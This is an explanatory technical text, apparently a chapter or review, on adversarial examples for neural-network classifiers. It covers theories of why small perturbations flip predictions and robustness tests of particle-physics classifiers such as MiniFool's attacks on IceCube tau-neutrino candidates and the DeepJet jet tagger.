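The attacks so far compute a new change for every input. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that fools the network on most inputs. For a logistic classifier, finding one takes no extra computation, because subtracting $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ lowers the logit by the same amount whatever the input. In the worked example, this change with $\epsilon = 0.25$ flips every class-1 input whose logit is below 1. In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Adding a single pattern with $\epsilon = 0.25$ to the digits of one class and subtracting it from those of the other raised the error rate to 99%.

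For deep networks, the attacker can build a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image, by going through a set of training images, adding a small correction each time the current pattern fails to fool the network, and projecting the total back into the budget. A universal perturbation usually needs a larger budget than a change made for one image. In physics, a shift common to all events resembles a miscalibrated instrument more closely than separate worst-case changes to each event do, but it is also easier to spot in a histogram.

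When a classifier's input comes from a camera, the attacker controls the object and not the pixels, so the change has to survive printing, lighting, viewing angle and the camera itself. Carlini and Wagner cite work from 2016 in which adversarial images still fooled a network after being photographed. Attackers usually simulate these distortions and optimise the average loss over many simulated views. They often allow a much larger perturbation but confine it to a sticker or patch.

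## Why does a small change flip the prediction?

Gradient attacks succeed against almost every network that has had only ordinary training, and researchers still disagree about why. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are too linear. The early guess was the opposite, that deep networks are extremely non-linear functions that fit their training examples and behave erratically in between. Adversarial examples would then lie close to every input but only at isolated points, like the rational numbers among the reals. To check this, Goodfellow's group moved a handwritten 4 steadily along its gradient-sign direction and recorded all ten logits. The logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of step lengths. Classifiers with no hidden layers also failed as badly as deep ones.

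### How small changes add up

Suppose a logistic classifier has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. An attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The worst-case attack moves every input against the sign of its weight, so each change lowers the logit by 0.005 and together they lower it by 3.92. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel, and the logit typically moves by about $0.005 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$ in either direction.

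| Change of 0.1 to every input | Logit | Probability of the correct class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0.88 |
| Random signs, typical result | 1.86 to 2.14 | 0.87 to 0.89 |
| Worst-case signs | −1.92 | 0.13 |

The random and worst-case changes have the same L-infinity size (0.1) and L2 size (2.8), and differ only in direction. Random signs could flip this classifier's answer, but the chance is below one in $10^{44}$.

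For $d$ inputs and weights of typical size $m$, the worst-case change moves the logit by $\epsilon m d$ and a random one moves it by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{d}$. The ratio is $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 5 for 30 inputs, 28 for an MNIST digit and 518 for a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels. Goodfellow's group point out that an 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes below that size, but a linear classifier does because it adds up the effects of the small changes to every input.

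Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks are not linear overall. To test a network without such parts, Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. When they tried deeper networks with similar units, every version that resisted attack also did poorly on its training data.

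High dimension alone doesn't explain the fragility, though. An ordinary input also contributes 784 terms to the logit. If every input value were ±0.5 and matched the sign of its weight, the logit would be 19.6, and the worst-case change would remove only a fifth of it. The classifier in the table is fragile because the terms from a typical input mostly cancel, leaving a logit of 2, while the attacker's changes all push the logit in the same direction. A complete explanation must also account for why training produces such weights.

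Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raise two further objections to the linear account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Adversarial training can also make a network built from the usual nearly linear parts much more resistant, so those parts alone don't determine how vulnerable it is. Near-linearity does explain why one gradient step is so often enough to fool an undefended network.

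### Why random noise rarely finds the boundary

The cancellation of random signs can also be explained geometrically. If the decision boundary near an input is treated as flat, a change flips the prediction only if its component perpendicular to the boundary is longer than the distance to it. A random change of length $r$ spreads over all $d$ dimensions of the input, so its perpendicular component is typically about $r/\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so even a random change ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one typically covers only about 18% of the distance to the boundary.

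Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved that the chance of a random flip falls exponentially with the number of inputs in this setting, and extended the result to curved boundaries and more general data. They also measured the effect on real images. They split three datasets into two-class problems, trained a network on each, and attacked every image with a gradient method. For each image that the attack could flip, they then drew 2,000 random changes with L2 lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the smallest successful attack. For ImageNet they used two pre-trained networks. These are the results on test images, with medians over the two-class problems:

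| Data | Images an attack can flip | Flipped by random changes up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The figures for random changes are shares of the images that the attack could flip, and an image counts as flipped if any of its 2,000 random changes succeeded. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the nearest point on it, a random change ten times as long as the attack's would flip a CIFAR-10 image less than once in ten million tries. Yet 2,000 tries per image flipped 41% of the images. Either the boundary curves towards the images, or the attack often missed the nearest point. If the true distance to a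 flat boundary were half the measured one, about three random changes in a thousand would succeed.

Sutton's group trace the apparent stability to the margin, the gap between typical inputs and the boundary. In a variant of their model where typical inputs lie closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, random changes flip a fixed share of answers regardless of the number of inputs. A classifier with a modest margin therefore withstands random noise but not an attack. Training on noisy inputs doesn't help much. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, it left the networks about as vulnerable to attack and considerably less accurate. Goodfellow's group had also found little benefit on MNIST, where a network trained with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for one trained without them.

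Some theorists have made the stronger claim that no classifier can be robust on certain high-dimensional data. Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, so that a typical input lies about 28 from the origin, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian distributions implies that at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. Ilyas and colleagues object that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, add that such limits would also apply to human vision, yet people still recognise the altered images.

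Another geometric explanation is that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the thin region of input space where real images lie. Training provides no examples there, so the network's answers could be arbitrary. Goodfellow's group tested a version of this idea with a model that also learns the distribution of its inputs, and it misclassified 97.5% of adversarial digits. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites work by Stutz and colleagues that found adversarial examples on the manifold as well, so leaving it can't be the full cause. The 2026 paper proposes instead that the set of inputs a network treats as one concept has too many dimensions, and that removing adversarial examples would require reducing that number.

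### Useful patterns that people don't use

Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change:

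$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

An example with two inputs shows how a small change can flip the prediction. The first input has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second has means of +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 84% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses both and gives the second input forty times the weight of the first, because the second input's class means are further apart relative to its spread. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but a worst-case change of 0.2 to each input reduces its accuracy to about 8%,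 while the one-input classifier still scores 79%. The vulnerability arises here with only two inputs and no error in training. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a similar Gaussian problem and find that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one implied by the spread of the data.

To test whether real images contain such features, they trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong to people:

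1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. They gave each training image a new label. In one version they drew the label at random, and in another they always took the next class in the list, so that every airplane became an automobile.
3. They altered each image with projected gradient descent until the network strongly favoured the new label. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a nine-class version of ImageNet.
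4. They stored the altered image with its new label and discarded the original one.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pairs and tested it on the original test images, unaltered and correctly labelled.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Nine-class ImageNet test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
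| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second one should have scored about 10% on CIFAR-10. The next-class version is the harder test, because everything a person sees in those training images points to the wrong label. A network that relied on these visible features would call real airplanes automobiles and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from patterns that the attack added and that also occur in real images of the new class. The random-label figures are slightly weaker evidence. Gabriel Goh showed that the attack also shifts robust features a little towards the new label, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy.

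In the opposite experiment, the group rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It scored 85.4% on unaltered test images and 48.2% under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.25. A network trained normally on the original images scored 4.5% under the same attack. Both networks had the same design and training method, so the difference in robustness came from the training images.

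Neither experiment shows that every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and his co-authors don't claim that it does. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" because they come from blind spots in a particular set of weights, not from patterns in the data.

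### Too few examples

Weights can also be fragile because the network was trained on too few examples. Schmidt and colleagues study two classes whose $d$-dimensional inputs follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means. They prove that a single example can be enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, but that robust accuracy against perturbations of L-infinity size up to $\epsilon$ requires a number of examples that grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. With fewer, no learning method does much better than guessing under attack.

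A made-up case with 10,000 inputs shows how a classifier can tolerate large random noise but fail under a small worst-case change. Each entry of the first class's mean is +1 or −1, the second class has the opposite mean, and every input has added noise with a standard deviation of 4. If a single example of the first class serves as the weight vector, new examples of that class get a logit of about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,650, so mistakes are extremely rare. Each weight is the true value of ±1 plus noise of size 4, and the average weight has a magnitude of 3.3. The noise in the weights mostly cancels on ordinary examples, but an attacker can shift each input against the sign of its weight, so that every shift lowers the logit. A shift of 0.3 per input, far smaller than the noise already present, lowers the logit by about 9,900 and flips nearly half of the predictions. Averaging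 100 examples reduces the noise in the weights to 0.4, and the attacker then needs a shift of about 1.0 to do the same.

Real networks show a similar gap. Schmidt's group adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost all of the attacked training images correctly, but on test images it got about 87% of unaltered ones right and only 47% of attacked ones. They also trained networks on subsets of different sizes, and reaching a given accuracy always took more examples for attacked images than for unaltered ones. MNIST requires far fewer examples because its pixels are almost all black or white, so rounding each pixel to black or white undoes a small change. Adding a layer that roughly does this sharply reduced the number of training digits needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

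The additional examples don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that robust error has one part that measures ordinary accuracy and another that measures whether the prediction stays the same under attack, and that the second part can be estimated without labels. Extra unlabelled images improved robustness in their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models, and concludes that more data can either help or hurt a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

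Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem at first to contradict Schmidt's group. Both use the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. In the worst case over all data distributions, the number of examples needed for ordinary learning is proportional to this dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that the same holds for robust learning when some classifier in the family is perfectly robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that it also holds when no classifier in the family is perfectly robust. In this worst case, robust learning therefore needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning, whatever changes the attacker may make.

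The results are compatible. Linear classifiers on $d$ inputs have a VC dimension of about $d$, so the 2026 theorems allow for a number of examples proportional to $d$, well above the $\sqrt{d}$ of the Gaussian problem. Schmidt's group found a distribution on which ordinary learning needs unusually few examples but robust learning needs more.

The 2026 proofs also depend on how the learner uses its data. For some families, choosing the single classifier with the lowest error on attacked training examples, which is the goal of adversarial training, can fail no matter how much data there is. Both papers avoid this by training many classifiers on random samples of the data and taking a majority vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each training run keeps each example with probability one half. When a perfectly robust classifier exists, a run that includes an example correctly classifies every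 allowed alteration of it, so errors on that example come only from runs that left it out. Counting those errors gives the bound. Montasser shows that for some families the number of runs must grow exponentially with the VC dimension, so this approach can require a lot of computation.

More data can't remove all of the vulnerability if the classes overlap. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) consider problems where the probability of a class varies smoothly across input space, and compare robust error with the lowest error possible without an attacker. Suppose a small region of one class lies inside a region of the other. A classifier can either misclassify the inputs in the small region or draw a boundary around it and leave inputs near that boundary open to attack. In the worst case, part of the extra error therefore remains even when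 the classifier's designer knows the data distribution exactly.

### More features than neurons

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks have proposed a mechanism called superposition. A layer with $m$ neurons can represent at most $m$ features along perpendicular directions, but it can store many more if it lets the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few features are active at once. If the direction of feature $j$ is the unit vector $v_j$ and feature $i$ has strength $a_i$, the layer's reading of feature $j$ is

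$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j),$$

where $h$ is the list of the layer's values and the sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs most of the $a_i$ are zero and the interference is small, but an attacker can raise many of them slightly. Suppose 100 features share 20 neurons and every overlap has a size of 0.2, which is about the smallest typical overlap that so many directions allow. Changing the other 99 features by 0.1 each, with the worst signs, moves the reading by almost 2. The arithmetic is the same as for the 784 pixels, except that features take the place of inputs.

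Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was active, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. They could not vary superposition directly in a full-sized image network, so there they tested only whether robustness affects it. For ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a second model to rebuild each network's internal values from a few features at a time, and the rebuilt values were more accurate for the more robust networks. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but the measure is indirect.

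Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best attack on a small network from the overlaps between its class directions. Changes found by projected gradient descent closely matched the derived ones, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 neurons and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Much of this agreement is expected, because the main network in these tests is linear from its inputs to its logits, so the gradient points in nearly the derived direction. The researchers also found the predicted structure in attacks on larger image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The logistic classifier above, for example, is vulnerable even though it has no hidden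 features to overlap.

### Evidence from transfer between networks

Most of these explanations are compatible. Near-linearity and high dimension explain how a small change can flip the prediction, and non-robust features explain why training produces weights that allow this. Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features also explain why robust training needs extra data, because a network that has to ignore them learns less from each example. Superposition describes how a network might store its features, robust or not. The explanations differ more in what they imply about transfer.

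If adversarial examples came only from accidents of one network's weights, they should rarely transfer to other networks. High-dimensional geometry explains why each network has a decision boundary nearby, but it doesn't imply that two networks share that boundary, so it gives no definite prediction about transfer. Under the linear account, adversarial examples should transfer if networks trained on the same task resemble one linear classifier, a resemblance Goodfellow's group inferred from the networks' shared mistakes. An adversarial direction only has to line up roughly with a network's gradient, so a direction found for one network could also work on another.

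If a shortage of data causes the vulnerability, a change that fools one classifier should mainly fool others trained on the same examples. Schmidt's group prove that in their Gaussian problem a single change per class defeats every learning method trained on a given set of examples. Different training examples produce different noise in the weights. In the case with 10,000 inputs, the change of 0.3 that removes nearly all of the first classifier's logit lowers the logit of a classifier built from another single example by only about 600 out of 10,000. But in the 2013 experiments, altered digits also fooled networks trained on different digits. Features present in both training sets can explain that, unlike noise from small samples.

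Ilyas and colleagues tested their prediction by training five network designs on the next-class images, which they had built with a ResNet-50. The designs that scored higher on the original test set after this training were also more easily fooled by adversarial examples transferred from the ResNet-50. The group's account also fits the earlier finding that adversarial images made on an ordinary network barely affected Mądry's adversarially trained one, which would have learned to ignore the features those images exploit.

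Stevinson's group controlled how similarly their small networks arranged their features. As the arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98%. The arrangement depends on which inputs tend to occur together, so networks trained on similar data should have similar overlaps between features. This is compatible with the non-robust features account, because data with the same predictive patterns would produce both results.

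The clearest conflict is over whether adversarial examples exploit useful features or bugs, and the relabelled-data experiment can distinguish the two. Adversarial changes can teach a new network to classify unaltered images only if they carry real information about the target class. Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks or teach a new one to classify unaltered images, while those Ilyas's group made with standard projected gradient descent do both. So, at least for ordinary attacks on ordinary image classifiers, much of the vulnerability comes from patterns that predict the label.

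## What counts as a small change to a physics measurement?

For photographs, one number can limit the change to every pixel, because all pixels have the same unit and range and about the same precision. A classifier of particle collisions receives energies, angles, distances, particle counts and yes-or-no flags in one list. An attack allowed to change each of them by up to the same $\epsilon$ can give an event 11.3 particles or move an angle by a hundred times its measurement error. If the network misclassifies the altered event, a physicist learns little, because no detector could have recorded it.

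### Different errors for different inputs

The logistic classifier from the earlier worked example shows how much the choice of distance matters. Its input was (0.6, 0.1, 0.2), its weights were (1.5, −2.0, 0.5), and the shortest L2 route to the boundary had length 0.31. Suppose the three inputs are measurements, each with an error of 10%. If $\sigma_i$ is the error of input $i$ and $z = 0.8$ is the logit, the change that reaches the boundary with the smallest L2 length in units of the errors is

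$$\delta_i = -\,z\,\frac{\sigma_i^2 w_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2 w_j^2}.$$

| Input | Error | Smallest L2 change | The same in errors | Smallest change in units of error | The same in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | −0.18 | −3.1 | −0.50 | −8.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | +0.25 | +24.6 | +0.02 | +1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −3.1 | −0.02 | −0.9 |

The ordinary L2 attack puts most of the change on the second input, which has the largest weight. That input also has the smallest error, and the attack moves it by almost 25 times that amount. If we instead measure the change in units of each input's error, the attack puts nearly all of it on the first input, which still has to move by 8.4 times its error. A 10% measurement error could not plausibly flip this answer, although an L2 distance of 0.31 looks small.

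Physicists usually rescale inputs before training so that each has a similar spread across the data. This removes the units, but detectors still measure some inputs more precisely than others. A particle's charge, for example, varies between +1 and −1, so its spread is large, yet detectors seldom get it wrong. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics*, Flek and colleagues therefore give each kind of input its own error: 2% on momentum transverse to the beam, 0.1% on angles, 0.5% on a track's distance from the collision point, and none on charge.

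Percentages work badly for angles, though. The same percentage gives a jet at 0.01 radians an error 300 times smaller than a jet at 3 radians, although the detector measures both equally well and the zero of the angle around the beam is a convention. One of the two attacks in that paper avoids the problem near zero by treating any value smaller than 1 as 1 when it computes the error.

A test can also preserve the form of the data but change it by an unrealistic amount. *A Convolutional Neural Network based Cascade Reconstruction for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2021) describes a test that raised the simulated detector noise by 200%, 500% and 1000%. The network's results changed, but those of the standard reconstruction method barely did, because it relies mainly on the sensors that record the most light. IceCube's uncertainty on the noise rate is a few percent, so the test shows that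 the network is sensitive to noise but doesn't estimate the error on a real measurement.

### Rules that tie inputs together

Many physics inputs are functions of other inputs. Energy conservation relates a particle's mass to the momenta of its decay products, whatever the mass is. Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* and point out that most attack algorithms ignore such relations.

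Suppose a Z boson at rest decays into two electrons of 45.6 GeV each. Its mass is the sum of the two energies, 91.2 GeV. An attack that raises each energy by 2% and lowers the mass by 2% keeps every classifier input within a 2% error. But the new energies imply a mass of 93.0 GeV, while the mass input is 89.4 GeV. Analysis software calculates the mass from the energies, so it could never produce such an event.

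DeepJet, a jet tagger for the CMS detector, has many inputs of this kind. Bols, Kieseler and colleagues (2020), in *Jet Flavour Classification Using DeepJet*, designed it mainly to find jets that started from a bottom quark. A particle containing a bottom quark lives long enough to travel a measurable distance before it decays, so some of the jet's tracks start away from the collision point, at what physicists call a secondary vertex. Earlier taggers used only a few well-measured tracks. DeepJet uses nearly everything in the jet:

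| What the inputs describe | Inputs each | Maximum number | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole jet and event | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Charged particles | 16 | 25 | 400 |
| Neutral particles | 6 | 25 | 150 |
| Secondary vertices | 12 | 4 | 48 |

These add up to 604, although Bols and colleagues give the total as about 650. The network first compresses each particle's values, using the same small layers for every particle of a given type. Three recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time, then combine the charged particles, the neutral particles and the vertices. Eight fully connected layers turn the result into probabilities for six classes: three kinds of bottom-quark jet, charm, light quark and gluon. Bols and colleagues used about 130 million simulated jets for training and testing.

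Some inputs are whole numbers, such as the number of tracks in a vertex. Others are flags, such as whether a neutral particle is a photon, or fractions that cannot exceed 1. Several pairs of inputs are redundant. For example, DeepJet receives both the $\chi^2$ of each vertex fit, which measures how well the tracks meet at one point, and the reduced $\chi^2$, which is $\chi^2$ divided by the fit's degrees of freedom. An attack that raises one and lowers the other produces a pair of values that no fit could give.

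An attack can avoid these contradictions by changing only the raw measurements and recalculating everything that depends on them, but this requires running the reconstruction software inside the attack. Leaving difficult inputs unchanged is easier. Jung and his co-authors did this with categorical inputs, so they altered only 33 of the 153 inputs in a set of hospital records.

### MiniFool's cost function

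MiniFool, the algorithm that Flek, Janik and colleagues published in 2025, builds the measurement errors into the search for an adversarial example. It starts from the original event $x^0$ and changes the inputs step by step to lower the cost

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i - x_i^0}{s\,\sigma_i}\right)^2 + \beta\,\big(f(x)-g\big)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs, $f$ is the network's score between 0 and 1, $g$ is the score the attacker wants, and $\beta$ sets how much reaching $g$ counts. The first term is the average squared change in units of error. The attack parameter $s$ multiplies all the errors at once, so $s = 1$ means the errors as the physicist has estimated them and $s = 2$ means errors twice as large.

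For example, suppose two pixels of an IceCube image recorded 10 and 4 photoelectrons. A photoelectron is an electron that a photon knocks loose in a light sensor, and physicists measure recorded light by counting them. With 10% errors, $\sigma$ is 1 for the first pixel and 0.4 for the second. Shifting them by 1 and 0.2 moves the first by one error and the second by half an error, which adds $(1^2 + 0.5^2)/2 = 0.625$ to the first term. If the shift lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.14, with $g = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the second term falls from 0.98 to 0.02. This drop of 0.96 is larger than the increase in the first term, so the minimiser keeps the change. If the errors were half as large, the same shift would add 2.5 to the first term and the minimiser would not keep it.

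With $\beta = 1$, the second term can fall by at most 1, so the algorithm gains nothing from a change whose average square exceeds 1. Random measurement errors also have an average square of 1 in these units, so at $s = 1$ MiniFool's changes are no larger overall than ordinary measurement errors. However, the algorithm chooses the direction of its changes. A single input can still move by several times its measurement error if the others move less.

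Like MiniFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a distance plus a penalty. Multiplying MiniFool's cost by $s^2$ doesn't change where its minimum is, but moves $s^2$ from the distance to the penalty, where it plays the same role as Carlini and Wagner's constant $c$. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest $c$ that produces the wrong answer and report the distance. MiniFool's developers fix $s$ and check whether the answer changes, or scan $s$ to find where it does. If the attack fails at a given $s$, that suggests errors of that size don't change the answer.

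In the logistic example with 10% errors, the minimum of MiniFool's cost crosses the decision boundary only at $s \approx 16$, or errors of about 160%. Quadrupling $\beta$ would halve this threshold, so whether a classification flips at $s = 1$ depends partly on the attack's settings. The size of the change, in units of error, doesn't have this ambiguity.

Carlini and Wagner's penalty compares logits, while MiniFool's uses the score, whose slope with respect to the logit is $f(1-f)$. That slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99, so the penalty gives the minimiser a weak gradient on the events that the network classifies most confidently. If the minimiser finds no solution for such an event, one may still exist.

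### Handwritten digits and seven neutrinos

MiniFool was first tested on MNIST digits. A scanned digit has no stated measurement error, so any $\sigma$ is an assumption and the value of $s$ at which a digit's classification flips has no physical meaning. Comparing $s$ between digits is still useful. Digits the network had misclassified flipped at smaller values of $s$ than those it had classified correctly.

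The developers wrote MiniFool for IceCube, which has 5,160 light sensors on 86 cables, called strings, in a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. A tau neutrino, one of the three types of neutrino, can leave two flashes of light when it hits the ice at high energy. The first comes from the collision, which also produces a tau particle. The tau travels about 50 metres for each PeV ($10^{15}$ electronvolts) of its energy and usually makes a second flash when it decays. At the energies IceCube mostly detects, the flashes may be only about ten metres apart and hard to tell from the single flash of an electron neutrino.

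In *Observation of Seven Astrophysical Tau Neutrino Candidates with IceCube* (2024), Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues trained three networks to recognise the double pattern. Each event becomes three images, one for the string that recorded the most light and two for its neighbours. An image has 60 rows, one per sensor, and 500 columns, each covering 3.3 nanoseconds. Seven events from 9.7 years of data passed the cuts, which included a score of at least 0.99 from the network that separates tau neutrinos from single flashes. The collaboration expected about 0.5 background events and, under one of its estimates of the neutrino flux, 6.4 tau neutrinos. It ruled out the hypothesis that there are no tau neutrinos from space at about five standard deviations.

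MiniFool attacked the seven events with an error of 10% on each pixel and a target score of 0, which stands for an electron neutrino. It changed only pixels that had recorded light. This restriction is also physical, because many of the dark pixels correspond to times before any light from the event could have arrived.

In a simulated case, the attack lowered the network's tau score for an electron neutrino from 0.9907 to 0.1413. The largest change to any pixel was 2.2 standard deviations, which is not unusual among so many pixels. The developers also combined the probabilities of all the pixel changes into a single p-value of 1, so the changes taken together were smaller than random errors would normally be.

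Of the seven real candidates, one flipped at $s = 1$. The other six kept scores near 1 until $s$ reached about 10, which corresponds to errors of about 100% on every pixel, far more than IceCube's calibration allows. Simulated electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos typically flipped at $s$ of about 1 or less, while simulated tau neutrinos needed much larger values. MiniFool's developers consider the one flip consistent with the expected background of 0.5 events. With that background, the chance of at least one such event in the sample is 39%, so one suspicious candidate is not surprising, and the original significance already accounts for the expected background.

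Abbasi's group had run robustness tests of their own, including an attack that looked for physically reasonable pixel changes with the largest effect on the scores. One candidate left the signal region, but only when the average change over all pixels was at least 2.5%:

| Test on the seven candidates | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scaling of sensors | Within known detector and ice errors | Candidates leave the signal region in about 0.3% of trials or fewer |
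| Random changes to pixels | 10% | One candidate leaves in 2.1% of trials |
| IceCube's attack | As large as needed | One candidate leaves, at an average change of 2.5% or more |
| MiniFool | 10% errors, $s = 1$ | One candidate flips |
| MiniFool | 10% errors, $s \approx 10$ | The other six flip |

Both groups found one fragile candidate, plausibly the same one, but they disagree about whether the change that flips its classification is realistic. Abbasi's group say an average change of 2.5% is well outside their uncertainties, while the MiniFool paper treats 10% per pixel as a rough match to the experimental error.

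The disagreement probably comes from how errors are correlated across pixels. IceCube assigns a 10% uncertainty to the efficiency of its sensors, but an efficiency error multiplies all 500 time bins of a sensor by the same factor. An attack that changes each pixel separately can brighten one time bin and dim the next. On this point the collaboration's standard is more realistic. The flip at $s = 1$ is therefore better evidence that the candidate is close to the decision boundary than that detector errors could have caused a misclassification.

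### DeepJet under attack

For the third test, MiniFool's developers trained DeepJet on 8 million simulated jets, held back 2 million for validation and attacked another million. They merged the six classes into two, bottom-quark jets and everything else. Estimating realistic errors for more than 600 inputs would have been difficult, so they normalised the inputs' scales, gave every input the same error and varied only $s$. They limited the attack on the full million to ten steps per jet because each step takes a lot of computation.

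| Attack parameter $s$ | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.932 |
| 0.0002 | Almost unchanged |
| 0.0003 | 0.887 |
| 1 | 0.752 |

Changes of about 0.03% lower the AUC by 0.045, but this doesn't necessarily mean that calibration errors on jet energies, which are much larger, would do more damage. The attack coordinates hundreds of inputs separately for every jet, and some of those inputs can't change by 0.03% at all. The number of tracks at a vertex, for example, must be a whole number. The developers describe the result as a simple stress test and concede that their values of $s$ have no physical interpretation.

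The lower limit of 0.752 is doubtful as well. At $s = 1$ the assumed errors are as large as the normalised inputs, and changes that large should often make one kind of jet look like another. A full minimisation would probably have reduced the AUC further than the attack's ten steps did, so DeepJet's worst case is probably below 0.752.

The developers then chose 200 jets that the tagger had assigned to the bottom-quark class with a probability of at least 87%. Half were real bottom-quark jets and half were not. With up to 1,000 steps per jet, the real bottom-quark jets again withstood larger values of $s$.

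### Do wrong answers flip more easily?

All three tests gave the same ordering, on data as different as digits, neutrino images and jets. The ordering also makes geometric sense, because an event on the wrong side of a decision boundary is often close to the region of its true class, so a small change can move it back. An event that the network classifies correctly tends to be surrounded by others of its class.

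A simpler explanation is that misclassified events have lower scores on average, and a low score already marks an event as doubtful. The DeepJet test partly rules this out, since all 200 jets had scores above the same threshold. But correctly classified jets could still cluster near 1 and misclassified ones near 0.87. Comparing correctly classified and misclassified jets with equal scores would show whether the flip test adds information beyond the score.

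Even a real difference in flip rates may not identify a wrong answer in a small sample. IceCube expected 6.4 tau neutrinos and 0.5 background events. If 80% of background events and 5% of tau neutrinos flipped at $s = 1$, an average of 0.4 background events and 0.32 tau neutrinos would flip. These percentages are made up, but real ones could be taken from the simulation. A candidate that flipped would then have a 56% probability of being background, up from 7% before the test. That would be a strong reason to look at the event again, but not enough to discard it.

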